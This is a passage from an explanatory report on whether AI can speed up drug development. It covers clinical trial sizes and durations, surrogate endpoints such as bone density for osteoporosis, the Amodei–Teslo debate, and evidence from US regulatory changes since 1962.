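These measurements do not fully account for the eight years. They describe start-up fairly well and give a rough value for surrogates, but none of them separates the time a typical phase 3 trial takes to find patients from the time it takes to follow them. That split would best show how much time faster recruitment could save.

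### How many drugs get through

About one in ten drugs that enter phase 1 reach approval. Kimmitt and Vieira list estimates of 9.6%, 10.4%, 11.8% and 13.8% from studies that mostly cover the years since the late 1990s, and ITIF cites an industry figure of 7.9%. The estimates depend partly on the method. Wong, Siah and Lo, who got 13.8%, counted a drug as having passed phase 2 if it appeared in phase 3 and its phase 2 records were missing. The rate varies even more by year. In Aitken's data it fell from 24.5% in 2015 to 5.9% in 2022 and recovered to 10.8% in 2023.

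Success rates also vary widely between diseases. Wong, Siah and Lo found that 3.4% of cancer drugs succeed, against about a third of vaccines. Of the drugs that failed in phase 2 or 3 between 2013 and 2015, 52% failed because they did not work well enough and 24% because of safety problems (Harrison 2016, cited in Kimmitt and Vieira). Most of the others failed for strategic or commercial reasons.

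Yearly approvals have nonetheless risen. Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues count an average of 23 new drugs a year from 1980 to 1992, 30 from 1992 to 2012, and 45 from 2012 to 2022. FDA's drug centre had approved 46 by 9 October this year, matching its total for all of 2025, according to FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026). It approved at least three more in November (giredestrant, the stroke drug asundexian, and a drug for a rare stomach and bowel tumour), bringing the 2026 total to at least 49.

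A surge in new drugs from AI would take years to appear in launch counts. The IQVIA Institute expects 70–80 new drugs to launch worldwide each year over the next five years, compared with 79 in 2025. It bases this forecast on past success rates and the drugs already in late trials. A drug that an AI system designs next month will almost certainly not launch before the 2030s.

### Delay and throughput in round numbers

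Suppose a drug spends 5 years in the laboratory, 8 in trials and 1 in review, for a total of 14. The table shows what happens if one stage speeds up.

| Change | Years from start to approval | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | – |
| Instant review | 13 | 1.1 times |
| Trials take half as long | 10 | 1.4 times |
| Instant discovery | 9 | 1.6 times |
| Instant discovery and trials half as long | 5 | 2.8 times |

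Even perfect AI in the laboratory would make drug development only 1.6 times faster, and abolishing FDA's review would barely shorten it. Halving the length of trials would save less time than instant discovery, but it would matter more once discovery is fast.

Faster discovery, however, would raise yearly approvals only temporarily unless companies also started more projects. Suppose companies bring 100 candidates a year into trials and 10 of them succeed. If discovery became instant, the 500 candidates due over the next five years would all be ready at once. After that burst, companies would return to 100 candidates and 10 approvals a year.

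If AI triples the number of good candidates to 300 a year, approvals stay at 10 a year for the first nine years because the extra drugs are still in trials and review. Approvals then rise to 30 a year and stay there.

This works only if trial capacity triples too. If there are patients and hospitals for just 200 candidates a year, approvals stop at 20, and the other 100 candidates either wait or are never tested. Trials for common diseases need many patients. The asundexian trial enrolled 12,327 people, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 9, 2026* (2026). Reviewers would also have more work. In 2025 FDA's drug centre received more than 3,000 INDs, about 12,300 study plans and over 4,500 meeting requests.

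Companies can get more drugs from the same trial capacity by choosing better candidates. If 20% succeeded instead of 10%, 100 candidates would yield 20 drugs with no extra phase 1 trials, though more of them would need phase 3 trials.

FDA now accepts fewer studies for each approval. Kaplan found that the average number fell from 3.41 in 2016 to 1.39 in 2024. Companies often run two phase 3 trials at the same time, so dropping one reduces the number of patients and the money needed but saves little time. This may partly explain why development has not become faster.

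### Fewer drugs for each research dollar

Drug research has become much less productive. According to OpenAI's summary, the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research, after inflation, has fallen about 80-fold since 1950, halving roughly every nine years. Scannell and colleagues (2012) called this pattern Eroom's law, which is Moore's law (the steady doubling of transistors on a chip) spelled backwards. The decline happened even as DNA sequencing and chemistry became far cheaper. Better laboratory tools have not been enough to reverse it so far, which is a reason for caution about AI that mainly improves the laboratory stage.

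Scannell and colleagues proposed four main causes of the decline, but they did not measure how much of it each one explains. New drugs have to beat good, cheap ones already on sale. Regulators become stricter after each safety scandal and seldom relax again. Companies add people and spending too readily, and they rely too much on testing huge numbers of compounds against single molecular targets. ITIF also lists stricter regulation, alongside changes in science and a shift towards riskier targets, but it doesn't assign shares either, so any percentage for the regulator's part would be a guess.

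Stricter rules could explain much of the decline up to the 1980s, when both trials and review were getting longer. They explain less of the decline since 1992, because review has become much shorter and, more recently, FDA has approved drugs based on fewer studies. Trials have meanwhile grown more complicated. Aitken found that between 2013 and 2023 the number of patients and the number of conditions for joining a trial each rose by 32%, and the number of outcomes measured rose by 21%. Companies write the trial plans, though with FDA in mind.

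The decline in new drugs per research dollar also seems to have slowed. In Aitken's figures, research spending by large drug companies rose from $87 billion in 2014 to $163 billion in 2023, while new drugs launched worldwide rose from 54 to 69. Launches per dollar fell by about a third, and by much less after inflation, which is slower than Eroom's law predicts. The comparison is rough because smaller companies develop a growing share of new drugs, and the total excludes those companies' spending.

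## Would better drugs make trials shorter?

Faster laboratory work cannot shorten the eight years or so that a typical drug spends in trials and review. More effective drugs might, because a trial can be smaller and end sooner when a drug works very well. Amodei's forecast for medicine relies heavily on better drugs shortening trials in this way.

### Amodei's forecast

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in the 5 to 10 years after someone builds powerful AI. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, runs as millions of copies, can work alone for weeks, and can direct laboratory robots or technicians.

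Amodei thinks more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a tool such as CRISPR gene editing. He thinks better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. A small number of scientists make most of them, and some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because experiments take time and some have to wait for the results of others.

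He accepts that bureaucracy slows clinical trials, but blames much of the delay on drugs that "barely work or ambiguously work". The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and only a large trial can distinguish such a small gain from chance. Covid-19 vaccines worked very well and took nine months. If a good drug takes about a year from start to finish, and companies can test many at once, they can fit a few rounds of testing into 5 to 10 years.

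### Teslo's reply

Ruxandra Teslo, who has a PhD in genomics and co-founded a project to speed up trials, argues in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026) that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. AI may well raise the chance of success. But a company that is confident in its drug still has to recruit 1,000 patients across ten hospitals, then wait for them to respond to the drug and for any side effects to appear.

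Teslo, responding to a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, quotes Amodei as saying that trials will take one year. In the transcript, the host, Dwarkesh Patel, supposes a year, and Amodei says trials will go much faster than people are used to, "but not infinitely fast". The misquotation matters little, since Amodei's essay also suggests about a year per drug. Amodei also says in the interview that he worries about AI finding so many drugs that the approval pipeline jams, so he doesn't think better drugs alone would solve the problem.

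Teslo also argues that faster early trials would help AI develop better drugs. Large phase 3 trials mostly confirm whether a drug works, but small early trials also teach scientists how drugs and diseases behave in people. Most AI systems for drug development learn from cells and animals, and those results often don't hold in people. The systems need human data to improve, and they can get it only as fast as early trials run. Teslo would therefore like the US to copy Australia, where most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them and the company notifies the regulator. Industry leaders told her informally that trials there start about twice as fast.

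One reader commented at Asimov Press that the essay was about today's drug-design software, whereas Amodei means an AI at least as capable as the best scientists. Such an AI might invent faster ways of testing, like accurate simulations or lab-grown organs. That could happen, but simulations also need data. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, an earlier reply to Amodei, McCarty points out that biologists often cannot predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in a bacterium. He expects that building a realistic simulated cell will first take many more laboratory experiments.

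Teslo's distinction also leaves out the size of a drug's effect. A drug can be almost certain to work and still help only slightly, and proving a slight benefit takes a big trial. Amodei assumes large effects, which do make trials much smaller.

### How much a larger effect saves

For an outcome that doctors can measure in every patient, such as blood pressure, statisticians divide the difference a drug makes by the ordinary variation between patients (the standard deviation). The result is the standardized effect, d. If blood pressure varies by 10 points and a drug lowers it by 2, d is 0.2. A rule of thumb then gives the size of the trial:

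patients per group ≈ 16 / d²

A trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the drug's effect in standard deviations. A drug with an effect of 0.2 therefore needs 400 patients in each group, and one with an effect of 0.8 needs 25. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 sets a useless drug's chance of passing at one in forty, and the 0.84 sets a working drug's chance at four in five.

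Other trials count events, such as deaths or fractures. Most patients never have one, so the number of events matters more than the number of patients:

events ≈ 31.4 / (ln r)²

Here r is the risk on the drug divided by the risk without it, and ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies the formula to a disease in which 2% of untreated patients have an event each year. A patient-year is one patient followed for one year.

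| Cut in risk | Events needed | Patient-years needed | Patients, if each is followed for three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 630 | 35,000 | 11,700 |
| 50% | 65 | 4,400 | 1,500 |
| 80% | 12 | 1,000 | 340 |

The last row is approximate, because the formula is unreliable for so few events. But the reduction in trial size is very large, and a company can use it to run a shorter trial instead of enrolling fewer patients. For example, a trial of the 50% drug could follow 4,400 patients for one year.

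The breast cancer pill giredestrant cut the risk of death or invasive cancer by a bit over a quarter in a trial of 4,170 patients. By this formula, a trial of that size needs to follow patients for about two years to detect such an effect. If the pill had halved the risk, about seven months would have been enough.

Outside the Covid-19 emergency, even very effective drugs have usually taken much longer than a year. The cystic fibrosis drug elexacaftor took almost three years, and the fastest drug in Brown and colleagues' study took 2.7 years. Those drugs went through three trial phases, recruitment, and review under the existing rules, and a larger treatment effect mainly shortens the last trial.

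### What does not shrink

A trial of a few hundred patients can show that a drug cuts a risk by 80%, but many more people have to take the drug before anyone knows how safe it is.

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how many people it takes to rule out a rare harm. If n people take a drug and none suffers the harm, we can be 95% confident that the true risk is below about 3/n. Ruling out a harm as common as 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 people without a single case. The formula doesn't include the drug's benefit, so ruling out the same harm takes as many people for a very effective drug as for a mediocre one.

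Harms this rare do occur. In *Five Years of Denosumab Exposure in Women With Postmenopausal Osteoporosis*, researchers followed 2,207 women who had switched from placebo to the bone drug denosumab. Over two years, two of them had problems consistent with osteonecrosis of the jaw, in which bone tissue dies. A trial of a few hundred women would probably have missed these cases.

The rule of three works only for harms that people not taking the drug rarely suffer. Heart attacks are harder to link to a drug because people have them anyway. *Cardiovascular Outcomes Following Therapeutic Sclerostin Inhibition Compared With Alternative Anabolic Therapies* describes a trial of romosozumab, another bone drug, in 4,093 women. In the first year, 2.5% of those on romosozumab had cardiovascular events, against 1.9% on an older drug. That difference could easily be due to chance, and a trial would need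 about 9,400 women in each group to detect it reliably. A second trial, with 7,180 women, found no such difference. According to *Sclerostin and Cardiovascular Disease*, researchers who pooled four studies could not tell whether romosozumab cut major events by 17% or raised them by 57%.

International guidelines also set minimums for testing drugs that people will take long-term for conditions that aren't life-threatening. Regulators generally expect about 1,500 people to have taken the drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. Much of this can overlap with the trials of effectiveness, but the year of treatment can't be shortened.

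Some harms, such as cancers that a drug causes slowly, take more than a year to appear. A one-year trial will miss them even if the company enrols 50,000 patients instead of 5,000.

A very good drug can also make the next trial harder. Suppose a first drug cuts the yearly risk of heart attack from 2% to 0.2%. Doctors could no longer ethically give patients only a placebo, so a trial of a second drug that halves the remaining risk would need about 44,000 patient-years, ten times as many as if the risk were still 2%. Fewer patients would need the second drug, though.

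Benefits can also be slow to appear, and ageing is the extreme case. Suppose that about 2% of 70-year-olds die each year, and that this risk doubles every eight years. A pill that slowed ageing by a fifth would make it double every ten years instead. After five years, people on the pill would be only 8% less likely to die in a given year than everyone else. A trial counting deaths would need roughly 125,000 people for five years, or 12,000 for ten. Many people would want such a pill, but its effect in the first few years would be as small as a weak drug's.

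### The osteoporosis case

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, where scientists already have an unusually good way to pick drugs. Rats lose bone after their ovaries are removed, much as women do after menopause, and drugs that help the rats usually help women. Teslo reports that 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8% for all diseases. Yet she counts only two osteoporosis drugs in late-stage development.

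She blames the cost of testing. A phase 3 trial that counts fractures typically enrolls 10,000 to 16,000 people, follows them for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Those enrollment figures are at the high end. *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials* gives 5,000 to 10,000 women as typical, and both romosozumab trials enrolled fewer than 10,000.

The trials are large even though the drugs can work well. According to Entera Bio (2026), an Israeli company developing a bone-building pill, the density gains seen with the injected drug Forteo are associated with a 60% to 80% cut in spine fractures. The effect on other bones is usually smaller. *Diabetes Mellitus and the Benefit of Antiresorptive Therapy on Fracture Risk* compares fracture rates outside the spine in 15 trials. Among women without diabetes, the drug odanacatib lowered the rate from 21.7 to 15.8 per 1,000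 women a year, a cut of 27%. Detecting that difference takes about 17,000 patient-years. Hip fractures are rarer and more dangerous. If 0.5% of women break a hip each year, even a drug that halved the risk would also need about 17,000 patient-years, or nearly 6,000 women for three years.

This supports Teslo's claim that good drugs can still need long trials. Her other claim, that those trials deter investment in good candidates, has weaker support. The rat model helps less than the phase 3 figure suggests. *Novel bioactive compounds in the treatment of osteoporosis* reports that fewer than 15% of the osteoporosis drugs that entered phase 1 between 1990 and 2020 won approval, close to the 13.8% that Wong, Siah and Lo found for all drugs. The market also has problems that cheaper trials would not fix. *Proxy Praxis*, a series by the US think tank Institute for Progress, reports that fewer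 than 15% of patients who have had a fracture receive treatment. Romosozumab sold poorly because of its price, the injections and the heart warnings.

### Twelve years to replace fractures with a scan

Trials could be shorter if they measured bone density with a scan instead of counting fractures, but a key trial in the 1990s found that fluoride raised density without reducing fractures, because it made bone more brittle. From the middle of that decade, companies had to run large fracture trials to win approval.

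In 2013 a group of academics started a project called SABRE to show that bone density was a reliable surrogate after all. According to ASBMR's *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint*, they collected data on 160,000 patients in 52 trials from about 15 companies. They had to find old trials, some of which had changed owners in mergers, and negotiate for the data, but they did not need to run new ones. The Institute for Progress reports that the project raised about $2 million, less than half a percent of the cost of one fracture trial.

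By 2018 the group had its main result. Drugs that raised bone density more also prevented more fractures. The gain in density explained over 65% of the variation between trials in how well the drugs prevented spine fractures, and likewise for fractures elsewhere in the body. The link was weaker for hip fractures, partly because so few women had one. Discussions with the FDA then took another seven years.

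On 19 December 2025, FDA accepted the change in hip bone density over 24 months as a validated surrogate endpoint in postmenopausal women at risk of fracture. Experts who spoke to the Institute for Progress expected trials to shrink to between 500 and 1,200 people and cost less than $100 million.

Entera Bio says FDA will accept one trial of about 750 women with a 12-month endpoint. It planned to start in late 2026 and expects results in the second half of 2028, so even a trial with a 12-month endpoint would take around two years. Its chief executive had told the Institute for Progress that a fracture trial would be prohibitively expensive. In July 2026 investors put $275 million into the company, though its stock market value had been only $101 million, according to Globes' *Entera Bio raises $275m for Phase III osteoporosis drug trial* (2026). This is only one company, but it fits Teslo's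 view that shorter trials attract money.

The new endpoint shortens the test of whether a drug works, but smaller trials reveal less about harms. The Institute for Progress describes how Merck enrolled more than 16,000 women to test odanacatib. The drug prevented fractures, but Merck abandoned it after an analysis showed a higher risk of stroke. If romosozumab's heart risk is real and half of 750 women had taken the drug, there would have been about nine events in that group in the first year and seven in the other, a difference too small to notice. Entera's pill is less worrying than a wholly new drug because it contains the same active ingredient as Forteo, which patients have injected for years.

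Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, adds that the evidence comes from existing types of drug, so a drug that prevents fractures in a new way may need further proof. This could be a serious limit for AI, because the more original its drugs are, the less we can learn from old trials about whether a surrogate will work for them.

### Other ways to finish sooner

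Surrogates have been misleading in other diseases too. According to the Institute for Progress, FDA approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2021 because it cleared amyloid plaques from the brain, although several large trials had already shown that clearing them did not reliably slow mental decline. In breast cancer, bevacizumab delayed tumour growth, but later studies found that it did not help patients live longer. A 2024 review examined 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22 of them, there was no published pooled analysis of whether improving the surrogate helps patients. Only three of the other 15 had consistently strong support.

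AI could help by finding new markers and analysing old trials, as Teslo accepts. But proving that a marker can stand in for an outcome requires trials that measured both. SABRE could draw on decades of such trials, but none exist for a new marker of ageing, and the Institute for Progress expects that establishing such a marker could take decades.

Trials can stop early without using a surrogate. An independent committee looks at the results partway through and can end the trial if the benefit is already clear. Suppose a company expects its drug to cut a 2% yearly risk by 20%, plans for 630 events, and has the committee look after 315. Under the common O'Brien–Fleming rule, which requires much stronger evidence at the early look, the trial has about a one-in-five chance of stopping there if the drug works as well as expected. If the drug actually halves the risk, the trial will almost certainly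 stop. With 11,700 patients, it would end after about 1.8 years instead of 3.6. Early stopping saves the most time when a company has underestimated its drug, but it also shortens the comparison that might have revealed harms.

AI-predicted outcomes could reduce the number of patients a trial needs. A model predicts how each patient would do without the drug, and researchers compare the actual result with that prediction, which removes some of the variation between patients. The trial needs a quarter fewer patients if the predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the outcomes, and about half as many if the correlation is 0.7. Fractures are harder to predict than blood pressure because they depend partly on falls. Each patient still has to be in the trial just as long.

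AI could instead find patients at high risk. If the women in a fracture trial had a 4% yearly risk instead of 2%, the trial would need half as many patient-years, though its results would be weaker evidence about women at ordinary risk. Replacing the placebo group with predictions would save even more patient-years, but an error in the model could then look like a benefit of the drug.

### Which diseases fit which picture

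Amodei's picture fits diseases where patients get worse quickly, doctors can measure improvement within weeks or months, and a good drug could have a large effect. Examples include severe infections, advanced cancers that shrink visibly, and genetic diseases such as cystic fibrosis. Patients with deadly diseases may also accept more uncertainty about rare or late harms, so their trials can be smaller. Testing a very effective drug for these diseases in two or three years seems realistic. Finishing in one year would also require faster recruitment, shorter gaps between phases and quicker review.

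Teslo's picture fits diseases where the outcome is rare or slow to appear, or where healthy people would take the drug for years. Examples are preventing heart attacks in people at low risk and keeping early breast cancer from returning, unless a drug cuts the risk very sharply. A good surrogate can move a disease partway towards Amodei's picture. Blood pressure did this for stroke prevention, and bone density has now done it for osteoporosis, at least for testing whether a drug works.

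Amodei's list of what AI might achieve in 5 to 10 years includes preventing Alzheimer's disease and doubling the human lifespan, which both face the same problem as the diseases Teslo describes. He recognises the problem for ageing, and suggests that the most important thing missing may be a reliable marker of how fast a person is ageing. Without one, a drug that slowed ageing could exist for a decade before a trial proved it worked.

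## What happened when drug rules were tightened or loosened

A company that expects a trial to take ten years may never start it. Economists call this drug loss, and nobody can directly count the drugs that companies never developed. Drug lag is the milder problem of useful drugs arriving later than they could have. Much of the evidence on both comes from natural experiments, in which researchers compare drugs, countries or periods that a rule affected with those it didn't. These rules weren't assigned at random, so each result depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise.

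### Proof that a drug works

Before 1962, a US company had to show FDA that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked, and could start selling it if FDA raised no objection within 60 days. After the thalidomide disaster, Congress passed the 1962 Kefauver–Harris amendments, which required companies to provide evidence of effectiveness and get FDA's explicit approval before selling a new drug. Companies also had to file an investigational new drug application (IND) before testing a drug in people.

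The number of new drugs introduced in the US fell sharply after 1961. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) reports that companies introduced 233 new chemical compounds in the US from 1957 to 1961, 93 from 1962 to 1966 and 76 from 1967 to 1971. The FDA's average review time grew from 7 months to 27 months by 1967. By one estimate, the cost of developing a drug rose from $1.2 million to $11.5 million between 1962 and 1972. The share of drugs entering human testing that reached the market fell from about a third in the 1950s to less than a tenth later.

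The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known attempt to work out how much of this the law had caused. In a 1973 paper, he measured how closely the number of new drugs had followed demand from 1948 to 1962, using figures such as the number of prescriptions and spending on doctors. He then forecast how many new drugs would have appeared after 1962 without the law. Far fewer appeared, and he attributed the whole difference to the law. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile of Peltzman in a free-market magazine, reports that he estimated the net cost at $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

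A fall in new drugs does little harm if the missing ones were ineffective, and one purpose of the law was to keep ineffective drugs off the market. Peltzman checked whether the missing drugs were ineffective, using ratings from hospitals, state welfare programmes and the American Medical Association. Fewer than 10% of new drugs seemed ineffective both before and after 1962. If those ratings are right, the law reduced the numbers of effective and ineffective new drugs by roughly the same proportion.

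FDA disagreed. Its commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said in 1974 that the number of truly important new drugs had been fairly stable for 22 years. This is hard to check, because experts have never agreed on a list of important drugs. But Grabowski and colleagues point out that most academic lists showed a clear fall, as did at least one of FDA's own rankings. New drugs' share of prescription drug sales also fell, from 20% for drugs introduced from 1957 to 1961 to 5.5% for those introduced from 1967 to 1971, measured at the end of each period.

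Schmidt also argued that easy discoveries were running out. The previous generation had produced antibiotics, tranquillisers and drugs for high blood pressure, and each good drug left less room for the next to improve on it. New drugs were becoming rarer in England, France and Germany too. Peltzman could not rule out this explanation, because his method counted the effects of anything else that changed around 1962 as effects of the law. Doctors and companies may have become more cautious after thalidomide, for example, and companies might have adopted more expensive safety tests even without the law.

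Another economist, Martin Baily, tried to separate the effect of the law from that of the shortage of discoveries. He used the number of drugs introduced 7 to 13 years earlier as a rough measure of how many opportunities companies had already used up. With data up to 1969, he found that both mattered, and that the law had more than tripled the research spending needed to produce the same number of drugs. When Grabowski and colleagues added data up to 1974, his measure of used-up opportunities no longer had a detectable effect, so evidence from one country was not enough to separate the two causes.

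### Britain as a comparison

Grabowski and colleagues used Britain to estimate what would have happened in the US without the 1962 law. Britain had a strong drug industry and access to the same science, and thalidomide had harmed patients there too. It began checking the safety of new drugs before sale in 1963, as the US had done for decades, but did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971.

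They counted only the drugs discovered by each country's own laboratories. US companies usually launched drugs at home first and in Britain later, so a slump in American drugs also reduced the total number of new drugs in Britain. That weakens Schmidt's argument about falling numbers in Europe. The table compares discoveries with research spending, in constant 1963 dollars, from about five years earlier.

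| Years of introduction | New drugs per $100 million of research, US | New drugs per $100 million of research, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 23.2 | 40.8 |
| 1962–66 | 5.4 | 23.2 |
| 1966–70 | 3.9 | 14.4 |
| 1970–74 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the US and threefold in Britain. Grabowski and colleagues assumed that regulation caused none of the British decline, and that without the 1962 law US productivity would have fallen at the same rate as Britain's. Attributing the rest of the US decline to the law, they estimated that it made each new drug 1.8 to 2.3 times as expensive to develop. They think this is probably an underestimate, because British rules had also tightened somewhat and British companies developed many drugs with the US market in mind.

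One weakness of the estimate is that its early British figures cover only 1960 and 1961, so a few more or fewer drugs in those years would noticeably change the starting point. Britain's 1971 law, which required proof of effectiveness, provides a partial check. British productivity fell by 58% between 1966–70 and 1970–74, while US productivity fell by 26%. The larger British drop is consistent with such rules raising costs, but US companies were also moving research to Britain at the time, which makes the comparison less reliable.

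The 1962 law therefore probably doubled the cost of a new drug, and other causes explain the rest of the increase. Peltzman was right about the direction of the law's effect but overestimated its size. A doubling is also small next to the 80-fold fall in new drugs per research dollar since 1950, or more than six doublings of the cost. But the comparison measures only drugs per research dollar, so the loss was larger if lower profits also discouraged companies from doing research. Grabowski and colleagues cite an estimate that the pre-tax return on drug research fell from 22.8% in the early 1960s to 6.6% for drugs introduced from 1966 to 1972.

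American patients also had to wait longer. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, compared the drugs available in the United States and Britain after 1962 and found that useful ones tended to reach British patients first. The gap was much greater for heart drugs than for antibiotics. Proving that an antibiotic works is comparatively easy, because doctors can see within days whether an infection has cleared up.

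*PDUFA and Initial U.S. Drug Launches* (Olson, 2009) cites a later comparison covering 1977 to 1987, when Britain also required proof of effectiveness. Britain was ahead by 27.7 months on average, and by more than five years for drugs for lung and breathing problems. The effectiveness requirement is unlikely to explain this gap because both countries had it. FDA review time, which averaged about 31 months by the early 1990s, is a more likely explanation.

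### Paying for more reviewers

Congress tried to shorten the wait with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992. Companies would pay FDA a fee for each application to fund extra staff and better systems. In return, FDA promised to clear its backlog within two years and to act on 90% of priority applications within 6 months and 90% of standard ones within 12, later shortened to 10. The programme ran for only five years at a time, so FDA had to show that it was meeting the deadlines before Congress would renew it.

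Average review time for new drugs fell from 31 months in 1990–92 to 17 months in 1999–2001. The deadlines alone did not guarantee this because, as *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* points out, they required FDA to act on an application by a certain time, not to approve it. But FDA also approved 80% of applications, up from 66% before the law. Companies may have been sending in better applications, or FDA may have become more lenient. Researchers disagree about whether the deadlines made drugs less safe.

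Extra FDA staff seem to have shortened reviews considerably. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 additional staff. The amount of money for staff seemed to matter much more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers. At that rate, cutting reviews by 14 months would take a little over 400 more people. The relationship cannot hold indefinitely, since 300 more people would then cut a ten-month review to almost nothing.

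FDA gained staff, fees and deadlines together after 1992, so their effects are hard to separate. AIDS activists had also been pressing the agency to move faster. However, the study by Carpenter and colleagues begins 15 years before the first fee, so it does not rely only on the years when these changes coincided. It gives fairly good evidence that governments can speed up review by spending more on it, at least when a shortage of reviewers is causing the delay.

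Faster review also changed where companies launched their drugs. Olson examined 318 new drugs that FDA approved from 1990 to 2001. Companies launched 28% of the drugs first in the US when they applied before the 1992 law, 40% when they applied in the first five years after it, and 58% when they applied later. The last figure may be too high because it leaves out drugs still under review at the end of 2001, which would more often be those with slow reviews.

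Because the US might have become a more attractive place to launch for other reasons, Olson's model controls for the type of drug, its novelty, whether the company was American, and the general trend over time. Faster reviews still raised the likelihood of a first launch in the US by 14%, and other changes connected to the law raised it by about 30%. Europe was simplifying its own approval system in the same years, which should have drawn launches there.

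Launching a drug in the US before the UK gives Americans earlier access, but it doesn't increase the number of drugs. The number of new compounds that companies submitted to the FDA fell from 44 in 1997 to 22 in 2002. Olson notes that the decline could reflect trouble in discovering drugs, so it doesn't show that faster review failed to encourage research, though any encouragement was too weak to prevent the decline.

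Faster approvals at first hardly changed the total time needed to bring a drug to market, according to *Measuring the Pace of New Drug Development in the User Fee Era* (2000). When Congress renewed the user-fee programme in 1997, it also tried to shorten trials. FDA agreed to hold timely meetings with companies and could accept a single good trial in some cases. Average trial time then fell from 7.2 years for drugs approved in 1993–95 to 5.5 years for those approved in 1999–2001, but most of that gain had disappeared by 2005–07.

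FDA can also lose the reviewing capacity it gained. The fees are meant to supplement its ordinary budget, and ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for U.S. Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025) warned that cuts to that budget could force the agency to return fee money to companies. Congress also has to renew the programme every five years, next in 2027.

### Earlier advice for promising drugs

In 2012 Congress created the breakthrough therapy designation for drugs that treat serious conditions and that early results in patients suggest are a substantial improvement over existing treatments. Companies developing these drugs get frequent advice from senior FDA officials on how to design their trials, such as which outcomes to measure and what to compare the drug with. The legal standard for approval stays the same. FDA received no extra money for the program and had to take staff time from other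 work.

FDA chooses breakthrough drugs for their promise, and many treat cancer, so simply comparing them with other drugs would be misleading. Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*, studied 396 new drugs approved from 2006 to 2018, of which 60 had the designation. For each of the 60, they looked for a drug from before the scheme began that was similar in disease area, safety warnings, type of company and use of FDA's other fast programmes. They did the same for drugs without the designation, to measure how development times were changing anyway. They estimated the scheme's effect as the change in development time for breakthrough drugs beyond the change for the others.

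Breakthrough drugs spent 23% less time between the start of phase 3 and the application to FDA. A second method gave a saving of 356 days, against an average of 1,458. Review times did not fall, which is expected because the scheme's advice comes before the application. Development also did not get faster after 2012 for drugs in Fast Track, an older FDA programme that offers many of the same benefits but not the intensive advice. This makes it less likely that serious-disease drugs were all getting faster for some other reason. Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2026) report the same 23% in the version published in the *Review of Economics and Statistics* in February.

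The matching cannot fully rule out that breakthrough drugs were developed faster because they were better. It did not include the size of a drug's early effect, which earns the designation and can shorten a trial. The 60 breakthrough drugs were also matched to only 23 earlier drugs. Two findings support the view that FDA's advice sped up development. If larger effects explained the speed, one might expect smaller trials, but the companies did not run them. The time saving in phase 3 was also greatest for companies with little experience of bringing drugs to market, which probably had the most to learn from FDA.

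Part of the time saving may have come from weaker evidence. Compared with what would be expected without the scheme, breakthrough drugs were about 16 percentage points less likely to have phase 3 trials that assigned treatments at random, and 45 points less likely to have trials that hid from patients and doctors who got the drug. Chandra and colleagues, one of whom works at FDA, reply that simpler designs can be appropriate. For example, if a cancer almost never shrinks by itself, shrinkage after treatment is good evidence even without a comparison group. Patients may also be more willing to join a trial if they know they will get the new drug.

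Chandra and colleagues checked safety by counting side effect reports per prescription in the first two to six months after approval. They found no detectable increase, and their estimates rule out a rise of more than about 20%. Total reports did rise, but so did the number of patients using the drugs. These results are reassuring about common early side effects, but they don't cover harms that take years to appear or show whether the drugs worked as well as their less rigorous trials suggested.

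### Cancers with quick and slow trials

The effect of trial length on what companies choose to develop is clearest in cancer research, because doctors record both the organ and the stage of a patient's cancer. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, working paper 2013, journal article 2015) combined these records with a registry of US cancer trials from 1973 to 2011. Most trials had to show that patients lived longer, so trials took longer when patients usually survived longer.

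A company funded a prostate cancer trial, published in 2011, that tested a drug in men whose cancer had spread. It took 3 years. The US government funded another trial, published the same year, that tested a treatment for cancer still confined to one place. It took 18 years.

Cancers with a survival rate 10 percentage points higher had about 9% fewer trials. Almost 12,000 trials were for cancers that had spread to distant organs, just over 6,000 were for cancers that had not spread, and fewer than 500 aimed to prevent cancer. Budish and colleagues suggest two reasons why companies prefer short trials. Companies file patents early, and these usually last 20 years from filing, so a long trial leaves less time to sell the drug without competition. Managers and investors may also care too much about early profits.

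Early cancers might instead be scientifically harder to treat, or there might be less demand for new treatments. To test this, Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas. Doctors can examine blood and bone marrow to see whether these cancers respond to a drug, and FDA has long accepted such responses as a surrogate endpoint. Surrogates were the basis for approving 92% of the blood cancer drugs in their sample, against 53% of the drugs for other cancers.

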